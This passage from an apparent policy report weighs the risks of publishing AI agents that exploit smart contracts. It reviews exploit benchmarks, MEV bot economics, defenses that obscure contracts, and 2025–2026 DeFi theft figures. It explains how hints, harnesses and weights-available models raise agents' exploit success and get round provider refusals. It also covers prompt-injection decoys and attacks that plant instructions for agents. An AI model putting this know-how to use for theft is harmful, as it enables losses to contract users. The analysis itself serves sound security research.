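EVMbench uses flaws that human auditors reported, mostly in public competitions, instead of past thefts. OpenAI lists 117 flaws from 40 audits. Agents get credit for finding the reported flaws, for removing a flaw without breaking the contract, and for draining funds from a contract on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on exploits, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier.

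Press coverage such as The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* uses figures from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 120 flaws. In that version, the best agents found 45.6 percent of the flaws and fixed 41.5 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 percent on the exploit tasks, but *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that these tasks included only 24 of the 120 flaws.

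OpenAI acknowledges that the test is easier than real life in some respects. The private blockchain starts without the other contracts and trading pools that surround a real target, and heavily used contracts get more scrutiny than those in the audit competitions. When grading, OpenAI also has no reliable way to tell whether a flaw an agent reports is real if the human auditors didn't report it.

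OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, raised two further objections. Most of the audit reports were public before the models' training data ended, so a model might remember a flaw instead of finding it. OpenZeppelin's researchers also checked the newest part of the dataset and concluded that at least four flaws labeled high severity could not be exploited. Two of the supposed attacks depended on arithmetic errors that the programming language now blocks automatically.

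Four errors among 120 flaws would change a detection score by at most 3.3 percentage points. That hardly affects the finding that agents can exploit many flaws, but it could easily change which model ranks higher. When Peng and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and harness on the same flaws, only 2.5 points separated sixth place from thirteenth. They ran most combinations only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

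Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real thefts that occurred after mid-February 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade, or 65 percent. They then gave five agents six hours on each of the 22 contracts and asked for a profitable exploit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. The agents often gave up after several failed transactions or couldn't combine the necessary steps. Peng and colleagues argue that this contradicts EVMbench's conclusion that finding flaws is the main difficulty.

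Both critics have a commercial interest in the value of human auditors. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, and Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security firm. Their evidence is still useful, particularly the 110 failures, which are hard to reconcile with the other tests.

### Why the results differ so much

| Test | Cases | Help given to the agent | Best exploit result |
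|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, thefts after the training cutoff | 34 | Source code, details of holdings, starting funds, eight attempts | 19, by three models together |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 | Eight attempts | 12, by Mythos Preview |
| EVMbench | A subset of 117 flaws | A simplified blockchain | 71.0%, by GPT-5.3-Codex |
| CyberChainBench | 200 | Type and location of the flaw, a tool for checking exploits | 43.7% of the original profit on average, by GPT-5.5 |
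| Peng and colleagues, recent thefts | 22 | A copy of the blockchain, no hints | 0, by any of five models |

Two of these tests ran Claude Opus 4.6 with nearly the same basic harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. The model exploited none of Peng and colleagues' 22 contracts. In CyberChainBench it recovered an average of 37.4 percent of the original thief's profit, though it had 30 minutes per case instead of six hours. The agent in CyberChainBench was given the flawed function and the type of flaw, and it could test its exploits repeatedly and see how much they earned.

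The models' memory of older thefts can explain only a small part of this gap. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that exploit scores were 2 to 6 points lower on thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower, probably because a model can recognize a flaw from an old report more easily than it can write a new exploit for it.

Hints also raised scores substantially in EVMbench. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5 percent to 76.4 percent when the prompt explained how the flaw worked, and to 95.8 percent when it also explained how the test would grade the exploit. An agent unlikely to steal funds from a contract unaided may therefore do much better once somebody publishes a description of the flaw.

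Tools and starting funds are part of the harness, so a developer who publishes a good harness may supply much of what the unsuccessful agents lacked. The tests can't show how much, because nobody has run the same model on the same contracts with and without each kind of help. Peng and colleagues did compare harnesses for finding flaws, and found a difference of at most 5 points.

### The same harness with newer models

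In CyberChainBench, Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with three successive models and kept the tools the same.

| Model in Codex | Average share of original profit | Total simulated takings | Cost per exploit case | Flaws correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | $9.2 million | $0.34 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 | 37.5% |

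OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues published these results the following June. If a developer had tested a harness with GPT-5.2 and published it, its exploit score would have risen to 2.5 times the original within about six months, with no change to its code. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 barely changed the average score but more than doubled the amount of money taken, presumably because the newer model did better on a few contracts that held a lot of money.

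Defenders also benefited, but only in finding flaws. The share of flaws that the agent identified roughly doubled, but its repair success rate stayed below 25 percent with all three models. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, multiplying the attackers' success rate by 2.5 raises it from 2 to 5 percent, the point at which the release stops doing more good than harm. If the defenders' chance of preventing a theft also doubled, the release would still be beneficial. That gain is realistic mainly for contracts that have not launched, because many launched contracts lack the standard mechanism for replacing their code. Of the 541 incidents in CyberChainBench, 388 involved such contracts.

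When a contract is about to lose everything, a patch that stops legitimate transactions for a day could be the right choice for its owner. On CyberChainBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks, but all except 1.1 percent of the patches also stopped legitimate transactions. The benchmark counts such patches as failures because nobody could use the contract afterward.

A newer model isn't always better at everything. In Peng and colleagues' tests, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the detection score from 16.7 to 35.0 percent but lowered the exploit score from 45.8 to 32.0 percent. Most of these were single runs, so the fall may be due to chance. The overall trend is still upward, so a developer should ask whether the release would be acceptable if attackers succeeded two or three times as often.

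Providers of commercial models can limit this growth by refusing to help. Huang, Jiang and colleagues used special access programs that turned off safety filters where possible, so their scores may be higher than those an ordinary customer would get. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Such restrictions make a published harness less useful to attackers, but they also hinder defenders and make it harder for outsiders to measure the risk.

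Attackers can avoid the restrictions with little loss of performance by using a model with published weights. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered an average of 36.6 percent of the original profit, compared with 42.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It took almost as much money in total ($44.7 million against $45.5 million) and cost 37 cents per case instead of $4.45. If a scan cost 37 cents in Gervais and Zhou's model, attackers would break even at $740, so many more small contracts would be worth attacking. Outside defenders, who depend on rewards, would break even at $7,400.

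### Making contracts harder to scan

Developers can also try to make their contracts harder for agents to understand. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a defense called DeLLMGuard, which leaves a contract's source code public but separates it from the address people use, with intermediate contracts connecting the two. An agent that starts from the public address has to work out which contracts belong together before it can look for a flaw. The project's auditors get a map of the connections.

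Huang, Ji and colleagues applied the DeLLMGuard defense to copies of 387 contracts from SCONE-bench and ran GLM 5.2, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on them. The agents fully identified the flaw in 23.5 percent of runs without the defense and 6.6 percent with it. They usually found the next contract in the chain, but then failed to recover the readable code or misunderstood what it did. On the 341 contracts with the simpler structure, DeLLMGuard worked slightly better than hiding the source code altogether.

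It also raised the cost of finding each flaw. On the same 341 contracts, the cost of running GPT 5.5 rose from $42.64 to $49.46 while the number of flaws it correctly identified fell from 96 to 12, so the cost per flaw rose from about 44 cents to $4.12. For the other two models, the cost per flaw rose five- to sixfold. A thief who needs only one rich target might still pay that, but mass scanning of small contracts would be much less attractive.

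The protection doesn't depend entirely on secrecy. When Huang, Ji and colleagues explained the whole method to GPT 5.5, it identified 32 flaws, more than the 12 it had found without the explanation but only a third of the original 96. GLM 5.2 did no better with the explanation than without it. The results are much less certain for the 46 contracts that already used a replaceable design, which were too few to show a clear effect. In those contracts, GLM 5.2 found slightly more flaws with the defense and the explanation than with neither.

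A published harness could weaken this defense faster than those results suggest. The informed agents received a written explanation but no software to trace the connections. Once one developer writes and shares such software, every user can add it to their copy of the harness. Huang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that future agents and tools may reduce the effect.

The defense also hinders white-hats who scan contracts without the owner's help as much as it hinders thieves, and it leaves the flaw in the code for anyone who gets past it. It would mostly benefit new contracts, because the owners of many existing ones can no longer change how they are set up.

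## Measurements of bots that profit from transaction order

Tests on a copied blockchain show what an agent could take, but not how a market changes once many people run such programs. The longest public record of such changes concerns MEV, the profit from ordering blockchain transactions. Ethereum makes every completed trade public, and researchers have measured what bots earn there since 2017. Most of these bots followed fixed rules, so their results are a poor guide to how well an AI agent would trade. The results are more useful as evidence about the effects of open publication, because developers published some of the most important MEV tools.

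### How researchers identify the trades

Trades aren't labelled as arbitrage or sandwiches, so researchers write rules to identify them. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) counted a sandwich when someone traded just ahead of another user in the same direction and reversed the trade later in the same block. The amounts in the trader's two trades had to match within 10 percent, and both trades had to come from one account or go through one smart contract. The paper counted an arbitrage when a single transaction contained a series of trades that started and ended with the same token. Liquidations are the easiest to find because lending platforms record each one.

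These rules miss sandwiches that span two blocks, and bots that hide behind unrelated accounts. They can also mistake coincidences for sandwiches. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) looked for sandwiches on rollups, which are cheaper networks that process transactions separately and settle on Ethereum. More than 95 percent of the cases simple rules flagged failed basic economic checks, and the typical one lost money.

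The largest omission from early studies was arbitrage between a decentralized exchange and a centralized one such as Binance. Only half of such a trade appears on the blockchain, where it looks like an ordinary purchase or sale, and the other half is in the centralized exchange's private records. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) cites recent studies that put the volume of this arbitrage far above that of sandwich attacks and of arbitrage within the blockchain, although theorists had expected it to be modest.

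Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated what it earns. They looked for trades that had never appeared in Ethereum's public queue, came first in their pool in that block, and exchanged two tokens that Binance also lists. They then valued both tokens at Binance's prices a moment later:

revenue = value of tokens bought − value of tokens sold − fees

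The right moment to measure a trade's gain differs between searchers, the specialists who run these bots. For each searcher, Wu and colleagues used the time when trades typically showed the largest gain, often 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the block was due. The result is an upper bound, because selling on Binance pushes the price down by an amount outsiders can't observe.

### Estimates of the total

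Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) introduced the term MEV in *Flash Boys 2.0* and made the first large measurement. For nine months they ran up to six modified Ethereum computers around the world to record bots' bids for first place in a block. Most of these bids never reach the blockchain. Their revenue estimate counted only single transactions that made several trades and had a net gain in every token involved. Bots had made at least $6 million from such transactions on the few exchanges the study covered.

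In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Two bots made 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winner took about $267 and paid about $5 to the miner. (Miners assembled Ethereum's blocks until September 2022, when validators replaced them.) The most profitable bot in the study often gained from such mistakes, and people left public messages begging its owner for their money back. One wrote that it was for their education. Daian and colleagues couldn't verify these stories.

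Qin and colleagues covered 32 months and many more exchanges. They estimated profits of $277 million from arbitrage, $174 million from sandwiches and $89 million from liquidations. In its 2025 analysis, ESMA reviewed later estimates for Ethereum, including figures from the data company EigenPhi and from Flashbots, which builds MEV software.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
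| Daian and colleagues | Up to early 2019 | Arbitrage within single transactions, on a few exchanges | At least $6 million in revenue |
| Qin and colleagues | December 2018 to August 2021 | Arbitrage, sandwiches and liquidations | $540.5 million in profit |
| Flashbots, cited by ESMA | September 2022 to June 2024 | What validators received for their blocks | About $1.1 billion |
| EigenPhi, cited by ESMA | December 2022 to January 2025 | Arbitrage and sandwiches | $963 million in revenue, $417 million in profit |
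| Wu and colleagues | August 2023 to March 2025 | Arbitrage with centralized exchanges | $233.8 million before payments for a place in the block |

These figures overlap and measure different things, so they don't form a trend, and adding them would count some money twice. The Flashbots figure includes ordinary tips unrelated to MEV but leaves out what the searchers kept. ESMA also found little information about how EigenPhi calculated its numbers.

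Bots earn the most when markets are in trouble. In March 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank briefly pushed USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar, below that price. MEV revenue rose by 8,000 percent over three days.

### What happened after developers published their tools

In August 2017, before *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian and colleagues published a preliminary report on exchange bots. They had run a bot to check that the profits were real, and it captured 58 percent of the opportunities it tried for. Other bots soon outcompeted it. Most of the profitable bots in their data appeared shortly after the report, which they say "inadvertently sparked a thriving cottage bot economy". Their evidence for this is the timing, but trading in new tokens also boomed in late 2017, which would have attracted bots anyway.

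The effect of their next release, GasToken, is easier to see. It let users store up transaction fees when they were cheap and spend them when they were expensive. After its release, the amount of computation that bots paid for in each trade fell sharply, and Daian and colleagues say that GasToken became a requirement for competing. Early adopters presumably gained an advantage, but once everybody had it, newcomers simply had one more thing to learn.

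Flashbots ran a much larger experiment. Its founding statement, *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis*, posted in November 2020 (Gosselin, 2020), lists three aims: to make MEV visible, to open it to more people, and to spread its benefits. Large traders and miners had begun making private deals. Flashbots feared that without open-source tools MEV would become "an insiders' game", and that competition for it would congest the network and tempt miners to rewrite past blocks.

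Flashbots published software that let searchers send miners a package of transactions with a sealed bid. The miner chose the most profitable package, and the losing bidders paid nothing. Flashbots says that by April 2021, five months after the release, mining pools with more than 84 percent of Ethereum's computing power had adopted the software.

Flashbots also published an example arbitrage bot. Its documentation, *Simple Arbitrage Bot*, warns that the bot is "very unlikely to be profitable, as many users have access to it", which the theory of copied strategies would predict. Flashbots' GitHub page shows 768 forks of the bot, although many people who copy a project never run it. *It's time to /search on MEV-Share* describes a later example as "a starting point to build on". In *Artemis* (2023), the investment firm Paradigm announced an open-source framework for such bots, with one arbitrage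 strategy included.

From 2021, independent developers published sandwich bots too. Blockchain records show trades but not the software that made them, so they can't show how many users lost money to a published bot rather than a private one.

Weintraub, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2022), in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, compared Flashbots' results with its aims. The price of computation on Ethereum fell steeply in early April 2021, when miners were rapidly adopting Flashbots and before Ethereum's next upgrade. Prices probably fell because bots had moved their bidding to a separate auction, so ordinary users no longer had to outbid them. Prices rose again from September, when bot operators were using Flashbots less. Both changes are consistent with Flashbots lowering prices, but demand for computation also changes for many other reasons. Qin and colleagues doubted that such a system would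 relieve the public network much. They estimated that 56 percent of arbitrage transactions would still go through the public network even if miners with 90 percent of the computing power joined.

The number of searchers using Flashbots grew until August 2021 and then fell. Searchers made an average profit of 0.13 ether (Ethereum's currency) per sandwich without Flashbots and 0.02 with it, while miners made an average of 0.048 without it and 0.125 with it. Adding the two averages suggests that a sandwich took roughly the same amount from its victim either way, and that the miner's share was 27 percent without Flashbots and 86 percent with it.

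Qin and colleagues' model of a sealed-bid auction helps explain this. If n searchers each draw their value for an opportunity at random from the same range, the best bid for each is

bid = (n − 1)/n × value

Each searcher bids half of what the opportunity is worth when there are two of them, and 90 percent when there are ten. ESMA reports that searchers often pay out most of their revenue, and that the share can reach 90 percent or more. Opening the auction to more people therefore transfers most of the profit to whoever sells places in the block.

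Newcomers could also lose money. Weintraub and colleagues found that 1.58 percent of sandwiches made through Flashbots lost money because of faults in the searchers' own contracts, about $378,000 in total. They concluded that Flashbots had opened the infrastructure to more people but hadn't helped non-experts, who still had to write a contract and now faced more competitors. A language model makes writing the contract much easier, so a similar release today might attract many more beginners, though they would still face those competitors.

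**Concentration.** Two miners produced more than 90 percent of Flashbots blocks, and Weintraub and colleagues judged mining to be as centralized as before. Since the switch from miners to validators, specialist companies called builders have assembled most blocks and bid to have validators use them. According to ESMA, no builder had more than a fifth of the market between September 2022 and May 2023, but two builders appear to have produced 88 percent of blocks in October 2024.

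Weintraub and colleagues concluded that Flashbots increased the number of MEV transactions. This is plausible, since searchers could attempt sandwich attacks without paying for failures. But decentralized finance was also growing quickly at the time, which gave searchers more trades to attack.

Researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of publishing the software from the effect of the auction it created. A private company could have run the same auction with secret code, probably with a similar effect on fees and miners' profits. Ethereum also changed its fee rules in August 2021, which cut miners' income from ordinary fees. No comparable blockchain went without Flashbots long enough to serve as a control.

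Openness made the activity easier to study. Between November 2021 and March 2022, 81 percent of sandwich attacks went through Flashbots, which published the results, and 13 percent went through other private channels, most of which disclosed nothing. But Weintraub and colleagues complain that Flashbots didn't publish enough of its methods and that they got no reply when they asked for data on pending transactions.

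### Who earns the money now

A few large firms now dominate arbitrage with centralized exchanges. A study summarized in *Second Thoughts* (2026) found that one searcher made 55.7 percent of these trades between May and July 2023. In Wu and colleagues' data, which continue to March 2025, three searchers took 73 percent of the revenue over 19 months and about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2025. The number of active major searchers fell from 23 to 11, even though the number of daily trades grew about sevenfold from 2023.

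According to Wu and colleagues' figures, the 19 searchers whose income they could estimate paid builders 61 percent of it, or $143.7 million of $233.8 million. The largest of them, the trading firm Wintermute, earned a median of $1.65 per trade after these payments. Two of the leading searchers belong to the same business as a builder, so part of what they pay stays within that business.

Some smaller searchers do well by trading less popular tokens. They typically gain 0.2 to 1.2 percent on each trade, while the largest firms earn less than 0.1 percent on much bigger trades. The smallest of the 19 by volume made about $200,000 over the whole period, before staff and equipment costs. The list includes only searchers successful enough for Wu and colleagues to notice.

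Code is only a small part of what a business needs to profit from transaction order. Wu and colleagues also list capital, fast connections, and the risk of being left holding a token whose price falls. A published agent provides neither the capital nor the connections, and it doesn't remove the risk. It would have its best chance in thinly traded markets, where large firms' advantages matter less and prices are also easiest to move.

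### More accurate prices and what they cost

Arbitrage is clearly useful on decentralized exchanges because it updates a pool's price, which otherwise stays where the last trade left it even when the token's value changes elsewhere. Liquidation is also useful because it protects lenders from loans whose collateral no longer covers them.

The searchers in Wu and colleagues' study earned $233.8 million from trades worth $241.7 billion, or about 97 cents per $1,000. Most of that came from the people who deposited tokens in the pools, because the bots bought from them for too little or sold to them for too much. None of these studies measured how much more accurate prices became or what that was worth to later traders.

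Some of the cost probably doesn't make prices more accurate. When several searchers are ready to correct the same price, the payment to the builder mostly decides which of them gets to do it. Budish and colleagues found much the same in the race between high-frequency traders. Lower payments would leave prices about as accurate, but they wouldn't help depositors unless the exchange or its users received the difference.

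Sandwich trades are harder to defend. They earned an average of $16.8 million a month in EigenPhi's data, compared with $20.2 million for arbitrage. Over the 26 months, they took about $437 million from users through worse prices. Revenue measures users' losses better than profit does, because users also fund what the searcher pays to get the trade into the block.

These losses seem small when averaged. ESMA calculates that Flashbots' total of about $1.1 billion was 0.12 percent of the trading on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges, or $1.20 per $1,000. On Solana, another blockchain, one program took about $13.4 million from 1.55 million sandwiches in 30 days, or less than $9 each, which few people would notice losing on a trade.

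A few users lose far more. *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) describes a user who exchanged 220,764 USDC for USDT in 2025. Each token is meant to be worth one dollar. After a sandwich trade, the user received only 5,271 USDT, a loss of 98 percent.

MEV also harms people who never trade with a bot. Competition between bots raised everyone's fees in 2021. ESMA warns that the most successful extractors can invest more and push out smaller ones. If the MEV is large enough, a miner might discard recent blocks and replace them with a version that pays better. Qin and colleagues found 2,407 blocks in which the MEV was more than four times the miner's normal reward, enough to make this worthwhile for a miner with a tenth of Ethereum's computing power. They didn't show that any miner did it.

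ESMA doesn't assume that arbitrage is harmless, and suggests asking whether the trader had information or power that the user lacked. This is a sensible test for conduct on a blockchain, but it would make little difference to the case for publishing an agent, because traders with and without such an advantage can use the same release.

### Protections for users

*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) divides the defenses into those that hide transactions, auction the right to order them, return the profit to others, or redesign the service, and notes that the four types protect different people.

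The simplest protection against sandwich trades is a limit on the worst price a user will accept. Most exchanges' websites offer one, and *Privacy is Fungibility* gives this as a main reason why sandwich trades don't happen constantly. Traders in meme coins often set loose limits because prices change so fast, and ESMA says these traders are favorite targets. Small orders are also fairly safe, since a sandwich trade has to earn more than its fees.

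Users can also keep their orders out of the public queue, for example by using Protect, a private channel offered by Flashbots. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* found no sustained sandwiching on the major rollups with private queues, which is the best evidence that hiding orders works. But users have to trust whoever runs the private queue not to exploit their orders or sell access to them. ESMA cites a report that much of Solana's sandwiching came from a private queue run by a single operator.

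A different kind of service pays users for the opportunities their orders create. In Flashbots' MEV-Share, searchers bid for the chance to trade right after a user's order, and the user gets part of the proceeds. Flashbots published MEV-Share's software and example bots so that wallet makers and users could check how the auction works. ESMA found in 2025 that few people were using such services.

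MEV-Boost, the most widely used system, was designed mainly to let small validators earn as much from MEV as large ones, rather than to help traders. Builders use it to bid for the right to fill a validator's block, and validators use it for 85 to 95 percent of Ethereum blocks. ESMA cites research suggesting that competition between builders encourages them to extract more MEV in total, which would make traders worse off.

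Changing how transactions are ordered is more ambitious. A strict first-come, first-served rule starts a race for speed. Hiding an order's contents until its place in the queue is fixed still leaves details such as the sender's address visible. Batches like those Budish and colleagues proposed would remove most of the advantage of going first, but ESMA says all these designs currently have limitations.

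Some people set traps for sandwich bots by creating a token that looks normal but gives the bot far less than it paid for, then placing a large order as bait. One developer published such a token in 2021. Two brothers were criminally charged after allegedly taking $25 million from sandwich bots by exploiting a flaw in Flashbots' system. Traps work best against bots that don't check a token carefully before buying. Published bots are especially exposed because anyone setting a trap can read their code, and every unmodified copy has the same weakness.

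## Thefts and rescues recorded in decentralized finance

Anyone can see on a public blockchain how much a thief took and which address received it. If AI agents have made it easier to steal from smart contracts, thefts should have become more common as models improved. Security companies counted a record number of thefts in the first half of 2026. But most of the money went to people who stole keys or deceived employees, and investigators seldom learn what software a thief used.

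### Why the totals differ

The largest totals cover all cryptocurrency theft, including theft from individuals and from centralized exchanges. The Record cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that more than $3.4 billion was stolen in 2025. One attack on the exchange Bybit accounted for about 40 percent of that, according to Fortune (2025), and three attacks accounted for more than two-thirds.

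DeFi losses were much smaller. Immunefi, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), put them at $680.3 million in 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That was up from $534 million in 2024 but 74 percent below the 2022 peak of $2.62 billion.

Totals for the first half of 2026 differ mainly because some include phishing, in which thieves trick people into giving up access or approving a transfer. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) leaves it out. The security company CertiK includes it, and so does *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, a review by Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) for the analysis firm Global Ledger. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure for DeFi alone from the auditing firm QuillAudits.

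| Source | What it counts | Thefts, first half of 2025 | Thefts, first half of 2026 | Losses, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | Hacks, without phishing | 83 | 207 | $972 million |
| CertiK | Hacks and phishing | 345 | 344 | $1,316 million |
| CertiK, phishing subtracted | Hacks | 213 | 281 | $949 million |
| Sypalo and Syrotin | Hacks and phishing | 119 | 224 | $1,320 million |
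| QuillAudits, cited by The Block | DeFi hacks | Not given | 87 | $935 million |

Without phishing, CertiK's total is close to TRM's. One phishing theft of about $282 million from an individual's wallet explains most of the gap between TRM's total and that of Sypalo and Syrotin. QuillAudits counts far fewer thefts than TRM but reaches nearly the same total, because two attacks in April, on Kelp DAO and Drift, together took about $577 million and most of the others were tiny. Immunefi's figures for the half-year are identical to TRM's, so they probably come from the same data and don't independently confirm TRM's total.

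The 2026 total is even less useful for judging smart contracts. CertiK had counted a record $9.2 billion in losses by the end of October, according to a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). About $6.3 billion of that came from one attack on Binance, the largest centralized exchange. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how the attackers used fake job interviews and malware to get into employees' computers, then used stolen credentials to move the money. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

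Losses fell sharply in November. CertiK counted $268.2 million, including $207.6 million from 11 wallet breaches (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). PeckShield, a rival company, counted almost the same amount. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) traces about half of PeckShield's total to one French bank.

### More thefts, most of them small

All three companies with figures for both years found more hacks in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the increase ranges from 32 percent in CertiK's data to 149 percent in TRM's. CertiK's overall count, which includes phishing, hardly changed because phishing cases fell from 132 to 63. The wide range suggests that part of the increase depends on how thoroughly each company looks for small thefts.

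EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports 268 incidents in the third quarter, up from 222 in the second, with losses of $1.28 billion. Another estimate put the quarter's losses at $1.18 billion from only 107 incidents.

Most of the hacks in the first half exploited flaws in smart contracts. TRM put the median loss from all hacks at about $219,000 and the mean at $4.7 million. One would expect a growing number of small thefts if AI had made flaws easier to find, because contracts once too small to be worth a thief's time would become profitable targets. CertiK also found that a growing share of the exploited contracts were more than a year old, which would make sense if thieves were using AI to recheck old code.

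TRM's simpler explanation is that there are more protocols, tokens and contracts to attack. The stock of old contracts also grows every year. TRM doesn't give the number of thefts per contract, which would help show whether contracts have become more likely to lose money or there are just more of them.

The loss figures put an upper limit on how much money AI agents could have taken by exploiting code. CertiK attributes $152 million, or 12 percent of its total, to 204 code flaws. Sypalo and Syrotin attribute $529 million to 150 contract exploits, but this must include either Kelp or Drift, because their other categories are too small to hold both. Without that loss, the sum would be roughly $240 million, or 18 percent of their total. Even if AI agents had carried out every one of these smaller exploits, they would have taken less than a fifth of the money lost in those six months.

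### The April thefts and the dispute over AI

Mitchell Amador, Immunefi's chief executive, and the founder of OpenZeppelin both blame new AI models for a surge in attacks. They see many attacks firsthand, but their companies also sell protection against them. Immunefi's own figures are more reassuring about the amount of money lost than about the number of attacks. The company credits bounties, audit competitions and continuous monitoring for the fall in DeFi losses since 2022, and Amador told The Block that "the industry is learning." He may be right about both the surge and the learning, since attacks can become more frequent while the typical attack causes smaller losses.

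The strongest claim about AI's role in a large theft concerns the Kelp and Drift attacks of April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports TRM's view that the attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. TRM inferred this partly from a sharp increase in sophistication, but a well-funded state group could also have improved by hiring better people or preparing for longer.

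The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) calls the April thefts AI-driven. The entry lists deepfakes, deception and automated searches for flaws among the methods. But an AI system wrote it from press reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

An exploit agent is a less likely explanation for the April thefts because of how the attackers got in. The security company Blockaid says that two of the four largest attacks of the half-year began with deception on LinkedIn and ended with control over people who approve transfers. CertiK describes the Kelp attack as a compromise of the servers that supply blockchain data to software. Kelp's bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, relied on such data. TRM's half-year review, which doesn't mention AI, attributes both thefts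 to North Korea and describes them as compromises of infrastructure rather than opportunistic smart contract exploits.

In TRM's data, compromises of infrastructure and operations made up about 15 percent of hacks and 76 percent of losses. AI could have helped attackers with these too, by writing convincing messages or studying a company's staff. That would be a reason to worry about AI models in general, but it offers little evidence about the effect of publishing an agent that searches contracts for flaws.

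Recorded Future (2026), which tracks cyberattacks of all kinds, found that attacks using AI became more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly added to established methods. This is probably also the best description of the large crypto thefts, but it is less certain for the small ones, which few people investigate closely.

Some incidents labelled "AI" were not thefts by an AI, and counting them as such would exaggerate how often agents steal. Binance said that its attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Blockaid calls a $216,000 theft from Bankr the first exploit of its kind and expects more "AI agent incidents." Its examples, such as planted instructions that trick an agent, suggest that it means attacks on agents.

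### What would identify an AI agent

As with sandwich trades, the blockchain records a theft but not the software behind it. If a person and an AI agent write the same attack, their transactions will look the same.

Investigators look for signs of automation. In DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken describes identical exploit attempts on many contracts at once and attackers who probe thousands of contracts in minutes. Ajayi calls the attempts "consistent with scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance." These patterns are good evidence of automation, but ordinary scripts could produce them long before language models existed.

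An attacker stole about $26.4 million from Truebit. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, the same address had taken 5 ether from a smaller protocol 12 days earlier, worth about $15,500 at ether's price at the time of the Truebit theft. Chainalysis concluded that the attacker was searching methodically through contracts both with and without public source code.

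Chainalysis counted $36.7 million taken from contracts without public source code, and most of it appears to come from a single theft, at Truebit. Exploiting such a contract means working from its compiled instructions, which are slow for a person to read. Language models can do much of this work, so a steady rise in these thefts would be better evidence that attackers are using AI than a rise in thefts from contracts with public code. But one large theft doesn't show a steady rise, and skilled people already had software that partly reconstructs the original code.

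More convincing evidence would come from outside the blockchain. Police might find an agent's logs on a suspect's computer, or a model provider might match a customer's requests to the code used in an attack. The provider might also recognize the thief's harness, because a published harness often sends the same instructions with every request. There would be no provider records if the thief ran a model with published weights on a private machine.

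Decoys could help show whether uncaught thieves use language models. A researcher could put a small sum in a contract along with text that a language model would act on and a simple script would ignore. An attacker who followed the text would probably be using a model, but a careful attacker could remove the text before giving the code to a model.

Researchers could also estimate AI's overall effect without solving individual cases. For example, they could compare code exploits with key thefts before and after the release of a much better model. If exploits rose faster, and mostly involved the kinds of flaw the new model had improved on, AI would be a likely cause. This comparison wouldn't separate the effect of published harnesses from that of private ones.

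### When other people copy a theft

Thieves can sometimes copy someone who has already found a flaw instead of using an agent to find it. The clearest example is the theft of about $190 million from the Nomad bridge on August 1, 2022. A faulty update had made the bridge accept withdrawals it should have rejected. Once the first thief's transaction was public, other people repeated it with their own addresses as the recipient, which required almost no understanding of the flaw.

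Hundreds of addresses took part. Coinbase, an American exchange, later classified 88 percent of them as copycats and estimated that they took about $88 million. One person can control many addresses, so the number of thieves is unknown.

The Nomad theft shows that many people will take money from strangers when somebody else has done the difficult part. A ready-to-run agent likewise removes the need for skill. But a developer can't use Nomad to estimate what share of downloaders would steal, because nobody knows how many people saw the transaction and left it alone. The copycats also already knew the bridge was open, while someone with an agent would usually have to search for a target and might pay for many failed attempts.

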